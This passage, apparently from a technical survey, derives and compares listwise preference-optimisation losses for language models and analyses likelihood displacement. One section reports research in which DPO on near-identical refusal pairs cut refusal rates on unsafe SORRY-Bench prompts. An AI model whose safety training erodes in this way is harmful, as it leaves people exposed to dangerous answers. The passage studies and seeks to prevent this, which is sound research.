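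Zhu and colleagues use softmaxed rewards in practice. With these rewards and equal list probabilities, LIRE's coefficients are $(1/K-q_i)/(KT)$. These match the first cross-entropy step, divided by $K$ and with β replaced by $1/T$. The two methods therefore start in the same direction from equal scores, but LIRE's coefficients shrink as the list gets longer.

### Reverse KL

The reverse KL averages the log ratio over the list probabilities instead of the targets:

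$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Applying the same softmax derivatives gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial s_i}=p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right).$$

Qu and colleagues simplify this with the gap between the score and the target's log-weight, $d_i=s_i-r_i/\alpha$. The log ratio $\log(p_i/q_i)$ equals $d_i$ minus a constant that is the same for every response. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratios under $p$, so the constant cancels:

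$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial \ell_i}=\beta\,p_i(d_i-\bar d),\qquad \bar d=\sum_j p_j d_j.$$

Training raises a response whose gap is below the average and lowers one whose gap is above it. It stops when all the gaps are equal, which happens at the same scores that minimise cross-entropy. In their paper on EXO, Ji and colleagues omit the factor β from this gradient, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

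From equal scores, the coefficient is $-\beta(r_i-\bar r)/(\alpha K)$, where $\bar r$ is now the plain mean of the rewards. With α = β = 1, this is the same first step as maximising average reward with T = 1, and Qu and colleagues show that it also matches the standard policy-gradient step. Expanding the logarithm of the target explains the match:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i r_i-H(p)+\text{constant},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

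Minimising the reverse KL therefore favours both a high average reward and a high entropy $H(p)$, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the list. The entropy term has no effect on the first step from equal scores, because entropy is already at its maximum. In later steps, it stops the best response from taking all the probability.

The coefficient has no fixed upper limit, unlike the cross-entropy coefficient. If the faulty grader from the earlier example gives one of four responses a reward of 1,000 and the others 0, that response's reverse-KL coefficient at α = 1 starts at −187.5β instead of −0.75β. A small α has a similar effect. At α = 0.01, the best response in the four-response example has a coefficient of −37.5β.

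A one-hot target makes the reverse KL infinite, because the model gives some probability to responses whose target is zero. Ji and colleagues therefore use targets of 1 − ε and ε when the data contain only a preferred and a rejected response. The constant ε also sets the final score gap to $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ and the starting coefficient to a quarter of that gap.

| ε | Final score gap | Starting coefficient at β = 1 |
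|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.73 |

DPO's starting coefficient is 0.5 at β = 1, so comparing DPO and EXO at the same learning rate also compares different step sizes.

Like the average-reward loss, the reverse KL is slow to raise good responses that have little list probability. In the list where the best response has a probability of 0.01, its coefficient is −0.054, compared with −0.312 for the second-best response. The next table shows how much training, measured as the sum of the step sizes, a good response needs to reach half of the list probability. It assumes two responses with rewards 2 apart, scores that move freely, very small steps, and α = β = T = 1.

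| Loss | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Reverse KL | 10 | 66 |
| Average reward | 27 | 253 |

Starting from a probability ten times lower adds about 40% to the training needed with cross-entropy, but makes training about nine times as long with average reward. This problem rarely arises early in training when the score is a log ratio, because every response then starts with probability 1/K.

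### Forward against reverse KL

If the model can match every target, both directions lead to the same policy. Ji and colleagues argue that real models cannot. They cite a result from complexity theory that no practical token-by-token model can represent every distribution of the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{r/\alpha}$, or even rank the strings correctly for every such distribution. The direction of the divergence then affects which errors the model makes.

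For example, suppose two responses are correct and one is wrong, with targets of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the model can only either concentrate its probability on one correct response or spread it equally over all three.

| Model's list probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The forward KL is lower for the even spread, even though that gives the wrong response a third of the probability, whereas the reverse KL is lower when the probability is concentrated on one correct response, despite leaving almost none for the other.

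The difference comes from which probabilities weight the log ratio. In the forward KL, a response contributes $q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$, which grows without limit as the model's probability $p_i$ approaches zero, so the loss is very large when the model gives almost no probability to a response with a substantial target $q_i$. In the reverse KL, the contribution is $p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which shrinks to zero as $p_i$ does. The loss is large when the model gives probability to a response whose target probability is low.

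In the four-response example, the second-best response has a target probability of 0.237. If the model gives it zero probability and matches the target's proportions among the other three, the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL is $-\log(1-0.237)$, or 0.27, which is lower than its value of 0.55 when all four responses have equal probability.

Qu and colleagues turn the cost of neglect into a guarantee. If a response's target is at least $a$ and the forward KL is at most $D$, its list probability is at least

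$$a\,e^{-D/a-1}.$$

For a target of 0.237 and a forward KL of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is 0.057. For the worst response, whose target is 0.032, it is only 0.0005. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for responses with large targets, and it covers only responses in the list.

The reverse KL's gradients also make it hard to recover a response whose probability has fallen close to zero. If the second-best response has a list probability of 0.0001, the forward KL raises it with a coefficient of −0.237 and the reverse KL with about −0.0008. A temporary mistake can therefore last much longer under the reverse KL, even though both losses have the same solution.

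Ji and colleagues nevertheless prefer the reverse KL, because they object to spreading probability too evenly. They add that its entropy term already preserves some diversity. As evidence, they trained a model to continue film reviews and compared its probabilities with the ideal policy's on 256 sampled continuations of one prompt. EXO matched the ideal policy well on continuations that were likely under the reference model, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction, because DPO used targets of 1 and 0 and EXO used smoothed targets.

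They also acknowledge that a method that concentrates on the highest-scoring responses depends more on the reward model identifying them correctly. The forward KL has a clearer advantage for tasks with several valid answers and a reliable checker, and Qu and colleagues' forward version usually solved more problems when the model had several attempts. If a poor response would do serious harm, the reverse KL's tendency to avoid responses with low targets may be worth some loss of variety.

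### Rankings without rewards

The Plackett–Luce loss is minus the log-probability of the whole ranking. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}.$$

Each term is a cross-entropy with a one-hot target. For $k=1$, the target is the best response in the full list, and for $k=2$ it is the best of those left. The last term is zero because only one response remains. Liu and colleagues identify this loss with preference ranking optimisation (PRO) and with the listwise version of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues described but did not test.

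A response takes part in every choice up to the one that selects it, so the coefficient for the response ranked $m$ is a sum of softmax probabilities minus 1:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{PL}}}{\partial \ell_m}=\beta\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}-1\right).$$

For the four-response example, equal scores and β = 1 give these contributions:

| Choice | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 |
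|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | −0.750 | +0.250 | +0.250 | +0.250 |
| Second place | – | −0.667 | +0.333 | +0.333 |
| Third place | – | – | −0.500 | +0.500 |
| Total | −0.750 | −0.417 | +0.083 | +1.083 |

The loss pushes the worst response down harder than it raises the best, because the worst response loses every choice. This imbalance grows with the length of the list. With 16 responses, the starting coefficients are −0.94 for the best and +2.38 for the worst. Training also begins by raising more than half of the list, such as the top 5 of 8 responses or the top 10 of 16. Cross-entropy with a small α instead raises only the best response and any others with nearly the same reward.

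This loss uses the rewards only to rank the responses. Liu and colleagues' two lists, one with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, therefore produce identical updates.

| Labels | Plackett–Luce coefficients | Cross-entropy coefficients, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | −0.667, −0.167, +0.833 | −0.659, +0.326, +0.333 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | −0.667, −0.167, +0.833 | −0.034, +0.001, +0.033 |

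Ties cause a related problem. If the second and third responses in the four-response example had the same reward, the one ranked second would start with a coefficient of −0.417 and the other with +0.083, so training would raise one and lower the other because of an arbitrary ordering.

With one fixed ranking per list, the score gaps grow without limit, as in DPO with hard labels. But if many raters rank the same responses and their rankings follow a Plackett–Luce model, their disagreements carry information about the size of the gaps, and the loss is lowest when the scores reproduce the raters' choice probabilities. A reward model that ranks each list once provides no such information.

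Zhu and colleagues also object to the computation needed for a separate softmax at each position in the ranking. This objection is weak for language models, because each softmax involves only a handful of numbers, while computing the likelihoods requires running the model on every response.

### Weighting pairs by a ranking metric

LiPO-λ keeps DPO's comparison of pairs but gives them different weights:

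$$L_{\lambda}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\left|G_i-G_j\right|\left|\frac{1}{D_i}-\frac{1}{D_j}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a label between 0 and 1, and the gain $G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1$ is larger for better responses. The discount $D_i=\log(1+\tau_i)$ depends on $\tau_i$, the response's rank under the model's current scores. The gain and discount come from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of search quality that sums $G_i/D_i$ over the list, so good items add more when they are near the top. The weight $\Delta_{ij}$ is the amount by which DCG would change if responses $i$ and $j$ swapped places.

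Take the responses labelled 0.99 and 0.01 in the list above, and suppose the model ranks them first and third. With logarithms to base 2, their gains are 0.986 and 0.007, and $1/D$ is 1 for the first place and 0.5 for the third. The weight is

$$\Delta=(0.986-0.007)\times(1-0.5)=0.49.$$

For the responses labelled 0.51 and 0.49 in the other list, which are in the same places, the gains are 0.424 and 0.404 and the weight is 0.0098. The pair with the larger label gap has 50 times the weight. Swapping the first two places changes $1/D$ by 0.37, while swapping the third and fourth changes it by 0.07, so the loss puts more weight on the order near the top of the list.

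Each response's gradient coefficient is the sum of its weighted comparisons. Each pair raises the better response's score by $\Delta_{ij}\,\sigma(s_j-s_i)$ and lowers the worse one's by the same amount. The weights depend on the ranks, which change only when two scores cross, so the weights are constant between crossings.

In the four-response example, the labels are the average win probabilities, 0.77, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.23. If the scores are almost equal but in the right order, the coefficients are −0.279, −0.011, +0.101 and +0.188. If they are almost equal but in reverse order, the coefficients are −0.194, −0.089, +0.023 and +0.260. When training starts from the reference model, every score is exactly zero, so the first update depends on how the software breaks ties.

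The weights in LiPO-λ make label gaps affect how fast scores separate, but they don't set a final distance between the scores. Once the ranking is correct, moving the scores further apart still lowers every term in the loss. So although LiPO-λ uses more information than Plackett–Luce and leaves out tied pairs, it doesn't train towards a policy determined by the rewards.

### Smoothed ranking metrics

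Some methods train on the ranking metric itself, normalised DCG (NDCG), which is DCG divided by its highest possible value for the list. It equals 1 when the order is perfect. The metric changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training needs a smooth approximation. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) takes this approach because pairwise training does not guarantee a correct ranking of the whole list. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, replaces sorting with a table of weights that spreads each response over several places. For scores of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring response gets a weight of 0.73 for first place and 0.27 for second. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*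 (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) instead compares neighbouring responses repeatedly and swaps them partially, according to the difference in their scores. It scores each response by its average log-likelihood per token, plus an adjustment that requires a better response to beat a worse one by a margin.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an approximation that replaces each response's rank with 1 plus a sum of sigmoids, one for each other response. When all scores start equal, its coefficients are proportional to the average gain minus the response's own gain, so the first step resembles that of the average-reward loss. But with their chosen steepness of 25, the gradient from a pair falls by 97% once its scores differ by 0.2. Training then almost stops for that pair, regardless of whether its order is right or how far apart its rewards are.

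### Fixed weights and a quadratic penalty

Wang and colleagues developed LAIR for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The likelihood of an image is too hard to compute for these models. Their score measures instead how much better the current model removes noise from an image than the reference model does, which approximates the log-likelihood ratio. The loss is

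$$L_{\mathrm{LAIR}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i s_i+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i^2,\qquad w_i=q_i-\frac{1}{K}.$$

The derivative with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{LAIR}}}{\partial s_i}=-w_i+\frac{2\lambda}{K}s_i.$$

When training starts, all scores are zero, so the derivative is $1/K-q_i$ and equals the first cross-entropy step. The two losses then diverge. In cross-entropy, $p_i$ replaces $1/K$ as the model changes, and the push disappears when $p_i=q_i$. In LAIR, the weights never change. Without the penalty, they would push the scores apart at a constant rate forever. The penalty grows with each score until it balances the weight, at

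$$s_i^*=\frac{K}{2\lambda}\left(q_i-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

These final scores follow a different pattern from those under cross-entropy. In the table, λ is 0.5 for the four-response example, which makes the best response's final score similar under both losses.

| Loss | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, α = β = 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| LAIR, α = 1, λ = 0.5 | 1.58 | −0.05 | −0.65 | −0.87 |

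The rewards are evenly spaced, and so are the final scores under cross-entropy. Under LAIR, the gap between the best two responses is more than seven times the gap between the worst two, because the softmax exaggerates differences near the top. The second-best response also ends below its starting score under LAIR, whereas cross-entropy lowers its score only temporarily.

Changing λ scales all the final scores equally, so it doesn't correct their relative spacing. Increasing α does correct it, because the softmax is almost linear when reward differences are small compared with α. The final scores are then close to $(r_i-\bar r)/(2\lambda\alpha)$, and a smaller λ can restore their size.

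Completing the square shows that LAIR is a regression:

$$L_{\mathrm{LAIR}}=\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(s_i-s_i^*)^2+\text{constant}.$$

The other responses affect a score only through its target value $s_i^*$, which stays fixed during training. Liu and colleagues tested a similar regression that uses each response's average win probability as the target for its score.

A regression also determines the scores themselves, while the other losses determine at most the differences between them. In the four-response example, adding 1 to every score at the LAIR solution would increase the LAIR loss by 0.5 but leave the cross-entropy, reverse-KL and Plackett–Luce losses unchanged.

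## What the loss leaves free: absolute likelihoods and responses outside the list

Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies each exponential in the softmax by $e^c$, which cancels, so the listwise cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between scores. At β = 1, a response with a score of −1 is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, times as likely as under the reference model. Training can therefore lower the loss while making every listed response less likely, provided the better responses fall less than the worse ones.

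Suppose the four responses in the list have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. The remaining 0.50 goes to responses outside the list. At α = β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and reaches its minimum of 0.95 whenever the scores are 2 + c, 1 + c, c and −1 + c for some constant c.

| c | Loss | Probability of the best response | Probability of the whole list |
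|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the best response is less likely than before training, and the model writes a response outside the list 96% of the time. This could not happen under the assumption used in the earlier proof of the minimiser, that any two responses can share a list. When only four responses are listed per prompt, the unlisted ones can gain whatever probability the listed ones lose.

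Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the last row is the exact solution of a plausible-looking objective. DPO's loss follows from maximising reward with a KL penalty over all responses, but it also follows if the penalty covers only the responses in the data. In that second problem, let $M$ be the highest reward among the unlisted responses, which carry no penalty. Setting the derivatives equal gives

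$$\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}=\frac{r_i-M}{\alpha}-1.$$

If some unlisted response is at least as good as the best listed one, every listed response ends at no more than 0.37 times its reference probability. With $M=2$ and α = 1, the scores are −1, −2, −3 and −4, as in the last row. The result also applies to the listwise loss, which fixes the same score differences. But the result concerns optimal solutions and doesn't establish that gradient descent reaches this one.

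### Measurements of falling likelihoods

Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell during DPO training, and also during training on graded lists with the listwise cross-entropy loss. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon likelihood displacement, in which the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses falls along with the loss.

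Later studies mostly measured this decline for pairs of responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses fall on test data as well as training data. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three. The model's win rate against the model before this training dropped from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four. Overtraining could have caused both declines.

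Some fall is unavoidable. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-likelihood ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0,$$

so any change to the model lowers the log-likelihood of the average response. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work that concluded from this identity that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. The conclusion holds if preferred responses are typical of the reference model, which is roughly true when developers have just fine-tuned that model on them. It need not hold if they are better than average. In the three-response toy case at α = 1, moving from the reference model to the ideal policy changes the average log-likelihood by −0.27. But if the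 reference model writes two responses and a grader keeps the better one, the kept responses rise by 0.06 on average, and the discarded ones fall by 0.60.

### When each response has its own logit

A simplified model separates what the loss does from what a neural network adds. Give each possible response $y$ its own adjustable number $z_y$, called a logit, and let the model's probabilities be the softmax of all the logits. Raising one logit raises the log-probability of that response and lowers all the others:

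$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_k}{\partial z_m}=\mathbb{1}[k=m]-\pi_m.$$

Multiplying by the gradient coefficients $\beta(p_k-q_k)$ and summing over the list gives the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_m$. The terms containing $\pi_m$ cancel because the coefficients sum to zero, so the derivative is $\beta(p_m-q_m)$ for a listed response and zero for an unlisted one.

At β = 1, a step of size η therefore adds $\eta(q_k-p_k)$ to each listed logit and leaves the unlisted logits alone. The unlisted log-probabilities still change, because the total in the softmax's denominator changes. For a small step, the change is

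$$\Delta\log\pi_{\text{unlisted}}\approx-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(q_k-p_k).$$

A listed response changes by the same amount plus its own $\eta(q_k-p_k)$. The table applies this to the four-reward example, and its last column shows the probabilities when training finishes.

| Response | Starting probability | q − p at the start | First change in log-probability, divided by η | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
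| Reward 2 | 0.05 | +0.394 | +0.441 | 0.215 |
| Reward 1 | 0.10 | −0.013 | +0.034 | 0.158 |
| Reward 0 | 0.20 | −0.163 | −0.116 | 0.116 |
| Reward −1 | 0.15 | −0.218 | −0.171 | 0.032 |
| All unlisted | 0.50 | – | +0.047 | 0.479 |

The list's total probability initially falls because the two worst responses are also the most likely, and lowering them frees more probability than the best response gains. Even the second-best response becomes more likely, although the loss pushes its logit slightly down. But by the end of training, the list's total has risen from 0.50 to 0.52. If the best response had started at 0.20 and the third at 0.05, the total would have risen from the first step.

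The best response becomes more likely in every such case, whatever the step size. When the scores start equal, its logit increases the most unless all the responses tie, and unlisted logits don't change, so its share of the softmax total grows. But according to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the model, so a response that won a single comparison by luck can become less likely.

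Real responses also have far smaller probabilities than those in the table. If each listed response has a probability below $10^{-17}$, the sum in the formula is negligible and the probabilities of unlisted responses hardly change. So if the best response becomes less likely at the first step, or if a list of long responses loses a lot of probability, the cause must be parameters that the responses share.

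### Similar responses and shared parameters

In a neural network, raising one response's likelihood changes the likelihoods of others. For a small step on the listwise loss, the log-likelihood of any response $y$ changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-p_i)\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big\rangle.$$

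The inner product measures how much training on $y_i$ also moves $y$. In the four-reward example, suppose the best response's gradient has a squared length of 1 and an inner product of $\rho$ with each of the other three gradients. The best response's log-likelihood changes by $0.394(1-\rho)\eta\beta$, so it falls when $\rho$ exceeds 1. This can happen if the other gradients point in a similar direction and are longer, for instance because those responses have more tokens.

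Razin and colleagues derive a similar condition for pairs. Before predicting each token, a language model turns the preceding text into a vector called a hidden embedding. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2.$$

A high CHES score predicts that the preferred response will become less likely during training. To test this, models were trained separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the CHES ranking. In every model, the likelihood of preferred responses fell further in the groups with higher scores, while it rose in the groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier measure of similarity, didn't predict the falls. Pairs with high CHES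 scores often had a longer rejected response, which fits the condition on gradient lengths.

Displacement can occur even when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer "Yes" to a prompt and then used DPO to make it prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case, which is harmless. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

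Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding and a fixed vector for that token. Let the vectors be (2, 0) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes", so that the first coordinate measures negation. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference of their vectors, (−1, 1), which reduces the first coordinate. The three logits change in proportion to −2, −4 and +2. If the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the log-probabilities change in proportion to −0.4, −2.4 and +3.6. The probability of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss, but both probabilities fall and that of "Yes" rises.

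The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two responses to each from the model being trained, and labelled refusals as preferred over answers that complied. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. Training then reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. A list of near-identical refusals could cause a similar drop, especially if the developer standardises the rewards, which magnifies trivial differences between them.

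### Pushing down unlikely tokens

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) identifies another route, called the squeezing effect, which starts from the softmax over the vocabulary at each token. Lowering the log-probability of token $v$ by gradient descent reduces its logit in proportion to $1-\pi_v$. It also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gain the most.

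| Token | Probability | Change in log-probability when training pushes down D | Change when training pushes down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.36 |
| C | 0.09 | −0.44 | +0.25 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.52 | +0.17 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D also lowers B and C, and only A, the most likely token, gains. Pushing down A raises all the others. This is consistent with the separate-logit model, where the indirect effects of the upward and downward pushes cancelled, because they cancel only for tokens predicted from the same preceding text. Once two responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different texts, so a token that appears only in a rejected response gets a downward push with no upward push to balance it.

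Ren and Sutherland examined where probability goes when small Pythia and Qwen models are trained with DPO. The log-likelihoods of preferred responses, rejected responses and rephrasings of both all fell. They then took the most likely token at each position of the preferred response, and found that the total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Training was concentrating probability on outputs that were already likely, whether or not graders liked them. They suggest that this helps explain why such models repeat phrases.

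The effect should be weaker when the model being trained wrote the responses than when another model did, because it then gives most of their tokens a reasonable probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on a pair containing one may be small, yet the part of the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability can remain large and noisy.

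A few tokens may also account for much of a response's drop in likelihood. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose likelihood drops sharply. One token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005 lowers a response's log-likelihood by 4.6, about as much as if each of 500 tokens lost 0.9% of its probability.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, blame tokens that the two responses share. They argue that a rejected image description contains many correct words, and that lowering its probability also suppresses those words in the preferred description. This explanation can apply only to shared words that come after the responses diverge, because the two gradients cancel over an identical opening. They argue that, as a result of the suppression, the model relies more on learned language patterns than on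 the image and so describes things that aren't there.

Displacement often does no visible harm. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants, presumably because the probability moved to responses about as good as the preferred ones. But *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so when a correct answer loses probability, a wrong one is more likely to gain it.

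### Fixing the level of each score with NCA

Chen and colleagues proposed noise contrastive alignment, or NCA, to remove the free constant. Their listwise derivation asked which response in a list came from the ideal policy. NCA instead considers one response at a time and asks whether it came from the ideal policy or the reference model. If both sources are equally likely, the probability that it came from the ideal policy is

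$$\frac{\pi^*}{\pi^*+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r}{\alpha}-\log Z(x)\right).$$

The trainable model's version of this probability is $\sigma(s)$. Estimating $Z$ from the list gives the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[q_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-s_i)\right].$$

The first term raises each score and the second lowers it. The derivative with respect to $s_i$ is

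$$\left(q_i+\frac{1}{K}\right)\sigma(s_i)-q_i,$$

which is zero when $\sigma(s_i)=q_i/(q_i+1/K)$, or equivalently when

$$s_i=\log(Kq_i).$$

A response with a target above the average, $1/K$, therefore ends with a positive score, meaning it is more likely than under the reference model. In the four-reward example, the final scores are 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. They are 1 apart, as with cross-entropy, but adding a constant to all four would now raise the loss.

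The next table compares the final probabilities in the separate-logit model, again at α = β = 1.

| | Reward 2 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| After cross-entropy | 0.215 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.479 |
| After NCA | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.688 |

NCA leaves the best response less likely than cross-entropy does here, and it moves more probability outside the list. But it sets a level for each response's likelihood, which is an advantage when shared parameters would otherwise make every response in the list less likely.

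That protection develops only as training proceeds. At the start, every $\sigma(s_i)$ is one half, so NCA's derivatives are exactly half those of cross-entropy. If the first cross-entropy step lowers the best response's likelihood through shared parameters, the first NCA step does too. If all the scores later drop to −1, NCA's derivatives sum to −0.46, a net upward push, while those of cross-entropy still sum to zero. The push is weak when β is small. At β = 0.01, a fall of 20 in every log-likelihood gives scores of only −0.2, and NCA's derivatives sum to −0.10.

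In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the likelihood of preferred responses rose with NCA and fell with DPO, which they suggest explains NCA's better results on mathematics and coding. The likelihoods may have moved differently partly because NCA stops pushing down a rejected response once that response's own score is low, whereas DPO continues until the gap between the preferred and rejected scores is wide.

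NCA fixes the level of each response's score, but that level depends on the other responses in the list. A response with reward 1 has a final score of −0.05 in a list with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, but 0.95 in a list with rewards of 1, 0, −1 and −2. Cross-entropy fixes only the difference between any two responses' scores, so its targets can be consistent across lists. NCA's levels are consistent across lists only if each list's average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ is close to $Z$, which requires long lists sampled from the reference model. The lists in UltraFeedback are short and come from other models.

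### Changing the pairwise loss or the data

Other remedies reduce the downward push. Huang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's score by a number $a$ between 0 and 1, which they recompute as training proceeds:

$$L=-\log\sigma(s_w-a\,s_l),\qquad a=\frac{s_w-\delta(|y_w|+|y_l|)}{s_l}\ \text{ clipped to }[0,1].$$

The constant δ sets a target gap per token. For example, at δ = 0.1, responses of 20 and 30 tokens together have a target gap of 5. If their scores are 1 and −8, the actual gap is 9, so $a$ falls to 0.5 and the push on the rejected response is half as strong as the push on the preferred one. In tests on InternVL vision-language models, this adjustment reversed the decline in the preferred responses' scores. But the formula also weakens the upward push on the preferred response. Whenever $a$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the expression inside the sigmoid equals the target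 gap. With a gap of 5, the gradient on the preferred response is only 0.7% of its maximum.

Pipano and colleagues instead change the penalty from which they derive DPO. The usual KL penalty is lowest when a listed response has 0.37 of its reference probability. Theirs, based on the squared logarithm of the probability ratio, is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides β by the response's likelihood ratio, so a response that has become half as likely gets twice the β. The probability of preferred responses still fell, but less, and only 4.21% of those that dropped in the first pass kept dropping in every later one. After four passes, the model still beat its starting point 51.0% of the time. DPO was slightly ahead after one pass, so the benefit appeared mainly with longer training.

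Razin and colleagues found that selecting data worked better than changing the loss in their refusal experiment. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. The drawback is that this discards most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before running DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely, so pushing them down squeezes the other tokens less. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model beat one trained the usual way in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The method deliberately makes the model worse first, and it would be a poor choice if the rejected responses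 were dangerous.

### Adding a likelihood term or a KL penalty

A simpler remedy adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$ to the loss. The best response's gradient coefficient becomes $\beta(p_{\text{best}}-q_{\text{best}})-\lambda$, and the coefficients sum to −λ instead of zero. In the four-reward example with $\rho=1.2$, the listwise loss alone gives the best response a coefficient of 0.079β, which pushes its likelihood down. At β = 0.1, any λ above 0.008 makes the coefficient negative and reverses the push.

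But, as in reward-weighted fine-tuning, this extra push continues after the list probabilities match their targets, even if the best response in the list is still bad. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the added term kept refusals from dropping but raised them less than filtering the data did.

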